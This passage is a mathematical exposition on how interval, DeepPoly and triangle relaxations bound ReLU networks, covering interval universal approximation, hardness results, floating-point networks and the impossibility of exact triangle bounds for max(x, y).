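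With slices of height h, the network needs 3/h neurons and has an error of at most h/2. An error of at most 0.01 therefore takes 50 slices of height 0.02, which need 150 neurons.

### Slicing a general function

We could write down the slices of |x| because the region where |x| exceeds a given height consists of two half-lines. For a function of several variables, this region can have almost any shape. Vechev and colleagues therefore approximate each slice with a network that is fully on or fully off except near the slice's boundary.

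Let ξ₀ be the minimum of f over the whole domain, and let ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_N be heights spaced δ/2 apart, ending at the maximum. For each slice k from 0 to N − 1 we want a network nₖ with three properties, for every box B:

- its interval bounds lie within [0, 1];
- they are exactly [1, 1] if f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on all of B;
- they are exactly [0, 0] if f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on all of B.

The full network is n(x) = ξ₀ + (δ/2)·(n₀(x) + n₁(x) + … + n_{N−1}(x)).

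The theorem follows from these properties. Suppose that on B the minimum l lies between ξₚ and ξₚ₊₁ and the maximum u lies between ξ_q and ξ_{q+1}. All networks from n_{q+2} upwards have the bounds [0, 0]. The other q + 2 networks add at most δ/2 each, so the upper bound is at most ξ_q + δ, which is at most u + δ. The networks n₀ to nₚ₋₂ have the bounds [1, 1], and the rest add at least 0, so the lower bound is at least ξₚ₋₁ = ξₚ₊₁ − δ, which is at least l − δ.

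The error does not accumulate on a large box, even though f crosses many slices there and each of them gets the full range [0, 1]. When interval arithmetic adds these ranges, it allows all the slices to be on together or off together. This is correct because they are all on where f is largest and all off where f is smallest. The steps in the encoding of a monotone function add up without error for the same reason. Only the slices close to l and u, at most three at each end, can cause an error.

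### Building a switch for one slice

To build nₖ, Vechev and colleagues put a grid over the domain, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 over one grid spacing. Such a grid exists because f is continuous on a closed and bounded set. They enclose each box on which f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ in the smallest grid rectangle that contains it, which gives only finitely many rectangles. For each rectangle they build a bump, a small network that is 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid line. The network nₖ adds up these bumps and caps the sum at 1.

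If f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on a box B, then one bump covers all of B, and that bump's interval bounds on B are [1, 1]. The other bumps can only increase the sum, which is capped at 1, so nₖ also has the bounds [1, 1]. The construction needs rectangles of all sizes because, with only one bump per grid cell, a box that straddles two cells would give both bumps the range [0, 1]. The lower bound of their sum would then be 0, even though f is high on the whole box.

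The grid is fine enough that f is at least ξₖ₊₁ on each chosen rectangle and at least ξₖ within one grid spacing of it. So if f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on B, then B doesn't overlap any bump, and every bump has the bounds [0, 0], as does nₖ.

A bump in m dimensions is the minimum of 2m ramps, one for each side of the rectangle, with a final ReLU that removes negative values. Each ramp is 1 on the inner side and falls as we move outwards. The network computes minima from the identity

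min(x, y) = ½(x + y − |x − y|),

and interval bounds on this expression are loose. If x is at most 1 and y is at most d < 1, the upper bound on the minimum can be as high as (1 + d)/2 instead of d. Taking the minimum with a ramp that may be 1 therefore halves the distance below 1. With 2m ramps there are ⌈log₂ 2m⌉ rounds of pairwise minima. Vechev and colleagues make the ramps steep enough that the result is still negative one grid spacing away from the rectangle. With 10 inputs there are 5 rounds, and the ramps fall by 64 per grid spacing, from 1 to −63. After 5 halvings the upper bound is −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0.

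For |x| on [−1, 1] and δ = 1/2, the slice height and grid spacing are both 1/4. The network n₀ is on for |x| ≥ 1/2, n₁ for |x| ≥ 3/4 and n₂ only at |x| = 1. The last network, n₃, is never on because it would need |x| ≥ 5/4. The sum is a staircase slightly below |x|. Its interval bounds are [0, 3/4] on [−1, 1] and [0, 1/4] on [−1/2, 1/2], so both upper bounds are 1/4 too low, within the permitted 1/2. In the worked example of Vechev and colleagues, f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] with δ = 8/5, the top slice is also never on. The bounds on [−1, 1] are [−2, 6/5], and the true range is [−2, 2].

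### How large the network gets

For |x|, the number of neurons grows in proportion to 1/δ. The general construction grows much faster, because it may need a bump for almost every grid rectangle. A grid with 9 points along each side has 45 intervals per side, counting single points, so m inputs give up to 45ᵐ rectangles. That is 2,025 for two inputs and more than 10¹⁶ for ten. If the steepness of f is limited, halving δ doubles the number of grid points per side, which roughly quadruples the number of intervals per side and multiplies the number of rectangles by about 4ᵐ. Vechev and colleagues prove no bound on the network's size and leave the question to future work.

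### Tighter relaxations and other activations

Vechev and colleagues write that their theorem applies directly to more precise relaxations, such as CROWN and DeepPoly. The argument works for the triangle relaxation, whose bounds are never looser than interval bounds. It doesn't work for DeepPoly as it stands, because DeepPoly-1 can be looser than interval bounds even on a single ReLU. A verifier that computes both and keeps the tighter bound for each neuron avoids the problem.

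Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to networks with other activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. They call an activation squashable if it, or some function built from copies of it, never decreases and levels off at different finite values on the far left and far right. Sigmoid and tanh do this directly. ReLU doesn't, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) does. It is the clamp shifted by 1, rising from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0. The same formula works for softplus and ELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU.

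Such a function rises more steeply when its input is scaled up, so for large μ, t(μx) is close to a jump from one level to the other. The difference of two shifted jumps is an indicator for an interval. To get an indicator for a rectangle, Wang and colleagues add the indicators for its m sides and apply one more jump, which switches on only if all m of them are on, instead of taking minima. With ReLU, one bump takes 4m + 2 neurons instead of 10m − 3, or 402 instead of 997 for 100 inputs. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so they make the slices δ/3 high instead of δ/2 to absorb the extra error. The number of bumps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

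The activation must be restricted in some way, because networks with a polynomial activation and a fixed number of layers can't approximate every continuous function, even pointwise.

### Finding such a network is hard

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a better method could construct these networks efficiently. They considered an easier problem, which is to estimate the minimum and maximum of a network f from [0, 1]ᵐ to [0, 1] over its whole domain to within δ. Given a network of moderate size whose interval bounds are within δ of the range of f on every box, we could solve this problem by computing the bounds once. Converting f into such a network is therefore at least as hard as estimating the range of f.

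For δ ≥ 1/2, the estimation problem is trivial, since 1/2 is a good enough answer for both ends. Wang and colleagues prove that for every δ < 1/2 it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One such question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true, and any assignment that does so is the proof. coNP is the class for which a "no" has such a proof, and it includes the question of whether a formula is true under every assignment. A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for solving it would give one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP and in coNP have no efficient method.

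The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of k clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions, such as "X₁ is true" or "X₂ is false". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the negation of x becomes 1 − x. The network then works in three steps:

1. It maps conditions with a value of at least 0.7 to a number between 0.5 and 0.6, and those with a value of at most 0.6 to a number between −0.2 and −0.1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the sum for a clause is at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1 if one of its conditions holds, and negative if none does.
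2. It maps each satisfied clause to a number between 1/(2k) and 1/k, and each failed clause to −1 or less. One failed clause therefore outweighs all the satisfied ones.
3. It adds up the clauses and maps a total of at least 1/2 to an output above 1/2 + δ, and a total of 0 or less to an output below 1/2 − δ.

The maximum of this network is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. We can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable by estimating the maximum to within δ.

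Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. If the network runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision, the problem is what they call Δ₂-intermediate, which means that it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP but still lies in the class Δ₂. They define Δ₂ as the problems that we can state both as "there is an x such that for all y …" and as "for all x there is a y such that …", with a remaining condition that a computer can check in polynomial time. The statement "the range of f is [a, b]" can take both forms. Some inputs must produce a and b, and every output must lie between them. Neither requirement depends on the other, so we can state them in either order.

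Textbooks usually use the name Δ₂ for a class that may be smaller, the problems we can solve in polynomial time by querying an NP solver. Estimating the range is also in this class, because we can query whether any input gives an output above 1/2 and then narrow down the maximum by repeated halving. For δ = 1/4, one query for each end of the range is enough. A complete verifier answers such queries, so estimating the range is about as hard as running one a few times.

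The hardness result concerns finding the network and doesn't rule out a small one. If δ = 1/4 and no assignment satisfies the formula, all outputs of the formula's network lie between 0 and 1/4. A network that always outputs 1/8 then approximates it well enough and has exact interval bounds, but it is hard to determine that this small network is a correct choice.

### Networks that compute with floating-point numbers

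The theorems so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, or floats, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the results of most operations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that interval bounds can be exact in this setting. For any function f, continuous or not, with its values rounded to the nearest float, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds equal the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box of floats in [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs.

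This doesn't contradict the impossibility for |x|, because there are only finitely many floats. Over the real numbers, a continuous step from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between, and a box can end partway up the step. No inputs lie between two neighbouring floats, so a step can rise there without any box ending on the slope. The sliced network for |x| shows the same effect in exact arithmetic. If the only inputs were multiples of 1/4, both ends of every box would lie on slice boundaries, and the 12-neuron network would have exact bounds on every box.

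Rounding makes the proof harder. For example, if y is small enough, 1 + y rounds to 1, and the network that Vechev and colleagues use for min(x, y) returns a wrong value at x = 1. Hwang and colleagues design their network to avoid such errors, but they also use rounding to map all floats up to some threshold to one value and all floats above it to another. This gives exact indicators, from which they build indicators for boxes, then for arbitrary sets of inputs, and finally a sum with one slice for each float value that the function can take.

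The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The number format must have at least 5 bits for the exponent and at least 3 for the fraction, with an upper limit on the fraction that all common formats meet. This covers float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64.
- Every operation rounds to the nearest float, and sums run from left to right. The order matters because floating-point addition can give different results in a different order. The interval bounds use the same rounding, so they bound what the computer calculates and not the exact real-number result.
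- The activation must output exactly 0 at some input and a value of moderate size at another, without leaving the range between the two in between. It must also have a threshold that separates its smaller outputs from its larger ones, and it must not grow too steeply. Hwang and colleagues show that the correctly rounded versions of ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several others qualify.

Even the identity function qualifies as an activation, because rounding makes floating-point affine layers slightly non-affine. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation can compute only affine functions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that programs made only of floating-point additions, multiplications and constants, with no branches or loops, can reproduce every terminating program that takes finite floats and returns finite or infinite ones.

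The networks in the proof are far too large to use. For each set of inputs, the construction sums the indicators of all boxes inside the set. There are about 2.1 billion float32 numbers between −1 and 1, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁸ boxes for a one-dimensional input.

### Zero error and small error

Over the real numbers, every network that computes |x| has inexact interval bounds on some box. The approximation theorem is consistent with this impossibility because it only guarantees that, for every δ > 0, some network has bounds within δ of the exact ones on all boxes. Thinner slices reduce the error but never eliminate it.

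The theorem limits the absolute error, but the relative error can stay large. However small the slice height h is, the upper bound for |x| on a box [−s, s] with s ≤ h/2 is 2s, twice the true maximum.

For classification, the absolute error δ matters relative to the margin, the distance of the output from 0. If a function stays at least γ away from 0 on a region, a network that approximates it with δ < γ has interval bounds that prove the sign there. Wang and colleagues use this argument to show that every robust classifier has a provably robust counterpart, as long as its output stays away from the threshold between the classes. The argument is also consistent with the result about the three labelled points. The margin of 1 − |x| shrinks to 0 as the radius approaches 1, so no single δ is enough for every radius below 1.

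## Piecewise-linear functions of one variable under tighter relaxations

Interval bounds can be exact on every box only for monotone functions. They fail for |x| because they treat ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as independent. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation bound each neuron by linear functions of its input, so with a single input x, all bounds in the first hidden layer are functions of the same x. As a result, every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable can be represented by a ReLU network that these relaxations bound exactly. For functions that are neither monotone nor convex, we have only partial answers, except for relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly.

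### Two encodings of the absolute value

On [−1, 1], the upper lines of the two neurons in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. The lower lines are both 0 under DeepPoly-0, and x and −x under DeepPoly-1, so they add up to 0 in either case. Both versions of DeepPoly therefore return the exact range, [0, 1], and so does the triangle relaxation. All three are also exact on any box [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The upper lines then add up to −l at x = l and u at x = u, so the upper bound is max(−l, u), the true maximum.

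The absolute value also equals −x + 2·ReLU(x). The upper bound is still 1, because −x + (x + 1) = 1. For the lower bound, DeepPoly-0 replaces the neuron with 0, leaving −x, whose minimum is −1 at x = 1. DeepPoly-1 replaces it with x, leaving −x + 2x = x, whose minimum is −1 at x = −1. A verifier that picks slope 0 or 1 for each neuron therefore gets −1 either way. The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines at once, so the output is at least max(−x, x) = |x|, and the lower bound is 0.

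| Relaxation on [−1, 1] | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | −x + 2·ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| DeepPoly-0, DeepPoly-1 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Triangle | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

A lower slope of 1/2 would cancel the x terms in the second encoding and give the exact lower bound of 0. By the minimax theorem, the triangle bound for any network with one hidden layer equals the best DeepPoly bound over all lower slopes between 0 and 1. But the best slopes depend on the box, so no fixed choice of slopes matches the triangle bound on every box.

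### Encoding a convex function

Let f be a convex piecewise-linear function on [x₀, xₙ] with n pieces, breakpoints x₁ < … < xₙ₋₁ and slopes α₀ < α₁ < … < αₙ₋₁. At the breakpoint xᵢ the slope increases by γᵢ = αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁ > 0. Baader and colleagues encode f with one neuron per breakpoint:

h(x) = b + cx + γ₁·ReLU(±(x − x₁)) + … + γₙ₋₁·ReLU(±(x − xₙ₋₁)).

We can choose each sign freely, as long as we adjust b and c. If all signs are plus, b + cx is the line through the first piece, and each neuron adds γᵢ to the slope once x passes xᵢ. To flip a neuron, we use the identity

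ReLU(x − xᵢ) = (x − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − x),

which adds γᵢ to c and subtracts γᵢxᵢ from b. With n − 1 breakpoints there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such networks for the same function.

For example, let f fall from 4 at x = −2 to 2 at x = −1 and to 0 at x = 1, and then rise to 2 at x = 3. Its slopes are −2, −1 and 1, so γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 2. On the whole domain [−2, 3], the four encodings have these bounds:

| Encoding | DeepPoly-0 | Triangle |
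|---|---|---|
| −2x + ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | [−6, 4] | [0, 4] |
| 1 − x + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | [−2, 4] | [0, 4] |
| −2 + ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) | [−2, 4] | [0, 4] |
| x − 1 + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) | [−3, 4] | [0, 4] |

### Why every choice of signs is exact under the triangle

On a box [l, u], the convex hull of the graph of a convex function is the region between the graph and its chord, the straight line joining the graph's endpoints. Baader and colleagues prove that adding the hulls of two convex functions at each x gives the hull of their sum.

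This holds because the graphs of the two functions add up to the graph of their sum, and their chords add up to its chord. So any point a fraction t of the way from the graph of the sum to its chord is the sum of two points, each a fraction t of the way from the graph to the chord of its own function.

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the triangle is the convex hull of ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)) as a function of x. Multiplying by γᵢ > 0 preserves this, and the line b + cx is its own hull. So for any choice of signs, the triangle relaxation of h is the convex hull of f and gives the exact minimum and maximum on every box. The same holds for concave functions, where all γᵢ are negative.

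The argument fails when the coefficients have mixed signs. A negative coefficient turns the triangle upside down, so the upper bound of the sum combines the chords of the neurons with positive coefficients and the graphs of those with negative coefficients. This is why ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) got the bounds [−1/2, 1/2].

### Why only one network is exact under DeepPoly-0

DeepPoly uses the same upper lines as the triangle, so its upper bound for a convex function is exact for every choice of signs. The lower bound depends on the signs. DeepPoly-0 replaces each unstable neuron with 0, which leaves an affine function of x.

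Take a small box around a single breakpoint xᵢ. If the neuron there is ReLU(x − xᵢ), it is off to the left of xᵢ, and replacing it by 0 extends the left piece of f across the whole box. If the neuron is ReLU(xᵢ − x), the right piece is extended instead. Whether this gives the exact minimum depends on the slopes:

- If f rises on both sides of xᵢ, its minimum on the box is at the left end. The extended left piece has the correct value there, but the extended right piece is steeper and goes too low. The neuron must therefore be ReLU(x − xᵢ).
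- If f falls on both sides, the mirror image applies, and the neuron must be ReLU(xᵢ − x).
- If f falls before xᵢ and rises after it, both extensions go below the minimum. We need two neurons at xᵢ, one in each direction, so that replacing both by 0 leaves a constant. Their coefficients must be the slope on the right and minus the slope on the left.

If f has a flat piece between a falling and a rising part, the neurons at its two ends must also point away from it. So all neurons must switch on as x moves away from the minimum, and if the minimum lies inside the domain, no x term may be left over. None of the four encodings in the table meets both conditions. The second has the right signs, but with only one neuron at x = 1 it keeps the term −x, and DeepPoly-0 returns the minimum of 1 − x, which is −2. The third has no x term, but both of its neurons are active between the breakpoints, and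 DeepPoly-0 returns the constant −2 as the lower bound. The exact encoding is

ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1),

with two neurons at x = 1, where f has its minimum.

These conditions are also sufficient. If the box contains the minimum of f, every neuron is either off or unstable on it, so the lower bound is b, the minimum value. If the box lies to the right of the minimum, the neurons that are active on all of it add up to a rising line that matches f at the left end, and the lower bound is the value of f there. The same argument applies, mirrored, when the box lies to the left of the minimum.

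Baader and colleagues state the result for networks of the form b + Σ γᵢ·ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)), with all γᵢ positive and no separate x term. For every convex f with n linear pieces, exactly one such network is exact under DeepPoly-0. It has n − 1 neurons if f has a flat piece and n neurons otherwise. A strictly increasing f has its minimum at the left end of the domain, so the extra neuron sits there. For example, x + ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] becomes −1 + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x). The network is unique only within this form, since splitting a neuron into two copies with half the weight gives another exact network.

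### Why slopes 0 and 1 are equally expressive

The function f = ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1) is not exact under DeepPoly-1. On [−2, 3], the lower lines add up to −x − 1, which gives a lower bound of −4. Flipping every neuron fixes this.

Suppose x lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. DeepPoly-1 bounds ReLU(−x) by

−x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −l(u − x)/(u − l).

Adding x to all three parts gives

0 ≤ x + ReLU(−x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

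which are the DeepPoly-0 bounds for ReLU(x). Replacing every ReLU(v) by v + ReLU(−v) therefore turns a network that is exact under DeepPoly-0 into one that is exact under DeepPoly-1, and the same substitution works in the other direction. In the example, the flipped network is

−1 − x + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x),

and its DeepPoly-1 lower bound is (−1 − x) + (x + 1) + (x − 1) + (1 − x) = 0, as it should be.

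In deeper networks, the extra v has to get past the ReLU layer. Baader and colleagues allow skip connections, which add earlier values directly to later layers. Without skip connections, we can use ReLU(v + B) − B, where B is large enough to keep this neuron active on the whole domain.

### Comparing the solution spaces

A convex function with 21 pieces has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 choices of signs. All of them are exact under the triangle relaxation, but at most one is exact under DeepPoly-0. Baader and colleagues conclude that the more precise triangle relaxation allows an exponentially larger space of networks. They hypothesise that training with it could therefore produce better networks of the same architecture, if the difficulties of optimising tighter relaxations can be overcome.

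The count supports this only indirectly. All these networks compute the same function, so having more of them doesn't make any of them more accurate. It helps only if it makes training more likely to reach one that a verifier can bound well.

Counting sign patterns also makes the difference look more abrupt than it is. For every p between 0 and 2, the absolute value equals

(1 − p)·x + p·ReLU(x) + (2 − p)·ReLU(−x).

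The triangle relaxation is exact for all of these networks. DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 both give the lower bound −|1 − p| on [−1, 1], which is exact only at p = 1 but nearly exact when p is close to 1. Training therefore doesn't have to reach p = 1 exactly for the DeepPoly bounds to be useful.

### A hat that needs two layers

The hat function ReLU(1 − |x|) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and is 0 everywhere else. It is neither monotone nor convex nor concave. We can encode it with two hidden layers or with one:

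- nested: ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x));
- as a sum: ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

On the box [−2, 2], the function's true range is [0, 1]. In the nested network, the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) between |x| and 2, so the input w of the outer neuron lies between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation of the outer neuron then gives 0 ≤ y ≤ (w + 1)/2 ≤ 1, so the bounds on y are exact.

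The upper lines of the first and third neurons are 3(x + 2)/4 and (x + 2)/4, which add up to x + 2. The middle neuron has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound on the output uses its lower bound, max(0, x). The upper bound is therefore the maximum of x + 2 − 2·max(0, x), which is 2 and occurs at x = 0. The lower bound uses the lower bounds of the first and third neurons and the upper line of the middle one. It is the minimum of max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) − (x + 2), which is −1 and occurs at every x from −1 to 1.

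| Relaxation on [−2, 2] | Nested | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [0, 1] | [−4, 4] |
| DeepPoly-0 | [0, 1] | [−4, 4] |
| DeepPoly-1 | [−1, 1] | [−4, 4] |
| Triangle | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |

The triangle relaxation bounds the nested network exactly on every box. The inner part computes the concave function 1 − |x|, which the relaxation bounds exactly, and the outer ReLU maps this range to the correct output range. Interval bounds are also exact on [−2, 2], but on [−1/2, 1/2] they give [0, 1] instead of [1/2, 1].

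No network with one hidden layer can match this. Such a network is a sum P + N, where P collects the neurons with positive coefficients and any linear part, and N collects the neurons with negative coefficients. P is convex and N is concave. The hat bends upwards at −1 and 1, which N can't do, so P must have a kink at both points. The chord of P on [−2, 2] is therefore strictly above P at x = 0. The triangle relaxation's upper bound there is the chord's value plus N(0), which exceeds P(0) + N(0) = 1.

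### What is open for general functions

If two one-variable networks are exact on every box under the triangle relaxation, feeding the output of the first into the second gives a network that is also exact on every box. The nested hat is one example. The first network's bounds on a box B are its exact range, which is an interval. The second network is exact on that interval, so its bounds are the exact range of the whole network on B.

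Composition gives many functions that are neither monotone nor convex, including any that rise strictly and then fall strictly. We can make such a function concave by stretching its vertical axis, more at low heights than at high ones. The inverse of this stretch is monotone, so the original function is a monotone function of a concave one. Composition can also produce many peaks. For example, applying 1 − |2x − 1| five times gives a sawtooth with 16 peaks on [0, 1], using 10 neurons in 5 hidden layers.

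Composing monotone, convex and concave functions doesn't give every piecewise-linear function, though. Consider a zigzag that rises from 0 to 2, falls to 1 and rises to 3. If we built it this way, the first function that isn't monotone would fold the input at one of the zigzag's two turning points. The later functions treat both sides of the fold alike, so the zigzag would have to pass through the same heights on both sides, moving away from the fold, until one side ends. From the first turning point, one side falls from 2 to 0, while the other turns back at 1. From the second, one side rises from 1 to 3, while the other turns back at 2.

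The zigzag may still have an exact encoding, because networks can do more than compose such functions. Baader and colleagues' results table has question marks for general one-variable functions under DeepPoly-0, DeepPoly-1 and the triangle relaxation. The answer must be the same for both versions of DeepPoly, since flipping every neuron turns one into the other. If these functions have exact encodings under DeepPoly, they also have them under the triangle relaxation, which is at least as tight on any network.

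No later work seems to have settled the cases marked with question marks. Mao and colleagues write that networks bounded exactly by single-neuron relaxations can represent only functions of one variable, which leaves open whether they can represent all such functions.

### Joint constraints on one hidden layer

The question disappears if the relaxation may treat all neurons of a layer together. Baader and colleagues prove that every piecewise-linear function of one variable has an encoding with one hidden layer that such a relaxation bounds exactly on every box. The encoding is the one for convex functions with all signs plus, except that the γᵢ may now be negative:

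f(x) = f(x₀) + α₀(x − x₀) + γ₁·ReLU(x − x₁) + … + γₙ₋₁·ReLU(x − xₙ₋₁).

The proof needs only the fact that every point in the convex hull of a set is a weighted average of points in the set. The output is an affine function of x and the neurons' values, so its value at a point in the hull is the same weighted average of its values at points in the set. That average can't be below the smallest value or above the largest, so the output has the same minimum and maximum on the hull as on the set of values that the layer actually takes.

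For the hat on [−2, 2], let p, q and r be the values of ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). As x increases, the point (x, p, q, r) moves along a path made of straight segments, with these corners and endpoints:

| x | p | q | r | Output p − 2q + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hull consists of all weighted averages of these five points, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation's upper bound of 2 came from the point x = 0, p = 3/2, q = 0, r = 1/2, which is not in the hull. Only the last row has a positive r, so r = 1/2 requires a weight of 1/2 on that row, which makes q at least 1.

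Treating only some of the neurons jointly helps less. Using the joint hull of x, p and q with the triangle for r gives the bounds [−3/4, 3/2], and so does pairing q with r. Pairing p with r leaves the bounds at [−1, 2], because both neurons have positive coefficients and their triangles already add up to the exact hull of their weighted sum. M1 doesn't improve on the triangle either. All inputs of the layer are affine functions of x, so the hull of one neuron's output together with all of them is no tighter than its triangle.

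With one input, a function with n pieces gives n + 1 points in n dimensions, no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Their full hull is therefore a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and needs only n + 1 linear constraints. But we could find the range of a one-variable function just as easily by evaluating it at its breakpoints and at the ends of the box. The theorem matters because it shows that joint constraints remove the restriction on which one-variable functions have exact encodings.

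Joint constraints over a whole hidden layer are exact for every network with one hidden layer, whatever the number of inputs, because the output is affine in the hidden layer's values. With several inputs, though, such networks no longer compute every piecewise-linear function. If a second ReLU layer follows, its inputs range over the hull of the first layer's values in the relaxation, and a nonlinear function can have a larger maximum or a smaller minimum over the hull than over the values themselves. Even with one input, P1 is inexact for some deeper networks.

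## The maximum of two numbers under the triangle relaxation

Every monotone or convex piecewise-linear function of one variable can be encoded as a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly on every box. This does not extend to two variables. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing max(x, y), which is both monotone and convex, has exact triangle bounds on every box.

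### One neuron on the unit square

The shortest encoding is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, where x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the neuron's input z = x − y lies between −1 and 1. The triangle's upper line is therefore (z + 1)/2, and adding y gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. The lower bound is exact. Adding y to the triangle's two lower lines, 0 and x − y, gives y and x, so the relaxed output is always at least max(x, y), and its minimum is 0.

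The extra 1/2 arises at the corner (1, 1), where z = 0 and the triangle allows the neuron any value up to 1/2. This upper limit is the average of the neuron's values at z = −1 and z = 1, which are 0 and 1. Only the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give these two values of z, and their average is the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2). At the centre, a neuron value of 1/2 gives an output of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which doesn't exceed the true maximum over the square. But the triangle relates the neuron only to z, which is 0 on the whole diagonal, so it also allows the value 1/2 at (1, 1), where y = 1 and the output becomes 3/2. This can't happen with a single input x, because the input of a first-layer neuron determines x.

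Other encodings do no better on this square:

| Encoding, with z = x − y | Interval bounds | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| y + ReLU(z) | [0, 2] | [0, 3/2] |
| (x + y)/2 + ReLU(z)/2 + ReLU(−z)/2 | [0, 2] | [0, 3/2] |
| y + ReLU(2z − ReLU(z)) | [0, 3] | [0, 5/3] |

The one-neuron encoding has the same problem whenever the line x = y crosses the interior of the box. On a square of side w with two corners on that line, the upper bound is too high by w/2.

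We can find the exact range of this function without a relaxation. It never decreases when x or y increases, so on any box its minimum is at the lower left corner and its maximum at the upper right. Two evaluations are enough, which is why Baader and colleagues call the failure surprising. But this method is only valid if we already know that the function is monotone, and a verifier has to work for networks that we don't know to be monotone.

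### The theorem

**Theorem.** No finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box.

The network may have any width and depth, and may include skip connections. In their proof, Baader and colleagues restrict the network to a small part of the diagonal x = y, where most of it is affine, and then simplify the rest until only one neuron is left.

### A clean point on the diagonal

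Each neuron's input is a piecewise-linear function of x and y, so the places where it changes between negative, zero and positive form finitely many line segments and isolated points. A finite network has finitely many of these in total, and each one either runs along the diagonal or meets it in at most one point. So all but finitely many points of the diagonal are clean, meaning that close to them neurons switch only on the diagonal. At least one neuron switches there, because max(x, y) has its kink on the diagonal.

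For example, the network

y + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

also computes max(x, y). Its last two neurons switch on the line x + y = 1, which crosses the diagonal at (1/2, 1/2). On the square [1/8, 3/8]², away from this crossing, their inputs are negative and they drop out. What remains is y + ReLU(x − y), with an upper bound of 1/2 instead of 3/8.

The relaxation depends on the computed limits l and u rather than on the neurons' true inputs. These limits equal the true input when the box is a single point, and they change continuously as the box grows. So if a neuron's input at the clean point p is nonzero, both limits have the same sign as that input on any small enough box around p, and the verifier treats the neuron as stable.

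Each of the other neurons has input 0 at p. Because p is clean, this input is affine on each side of the diagonal near p and 0 along it, so the input has the form γz + α·ReLU(z) there for some numbers γ and α.

Baader and colleagues leave a small gap in this step. They sort the neurons near p into those that are always active, those that are never active and those that switch on the diagonal, and they argue by continuity that the verifier will sort them the same way on a small box. This argument can fail when a neuron's input at p is 0. For example, a second-layer neuron with input ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) always receives 0, but on a square of side w centred at p, the triangle relaxation bounds this input by [−w/2, w/2], so the neuron is unstable for the verifier on every such square. The proof still holds, because the replacements in the next step work for any γ and α, including γ = α = 0.

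### Replacing neurons without loosening the bounds

Near p, the only unstable neurons are ReLUs applied to functions of the single number z. Baader and colleagues simplify them with two lemmas.

The first lemma concerns sums of terms aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢz). Such a sum has only one kink, at z = 0, so it equals γz + α·ReLU(z), where γ is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the terms with negative wᵢ, and γ + α is the sum over the terms with positive wᵢ. This function is convex or concave, depending on the sign of α. Either way, the triangle relaxation of the simplified form is exactly the convex hull of its graph. Every convex relaxation must contain this hull, so the relaxation of the original sum can't be tighter. For example, 2·ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) becomes ReLU(z), and on [−1, 1] the triangle bounds improve from [−1/2, 1] to [0, 1].

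The second lemma deals with compositions. The function ReLU(γz + α·ReLU(z)) is 0 at z = 0, linear on each side and never negative, so it must be convex. It equals γ′z + α′·ReLU(z) with

γ′ = −ReLU(−γ) and α′ = ReLU(γ + α) − γ′.

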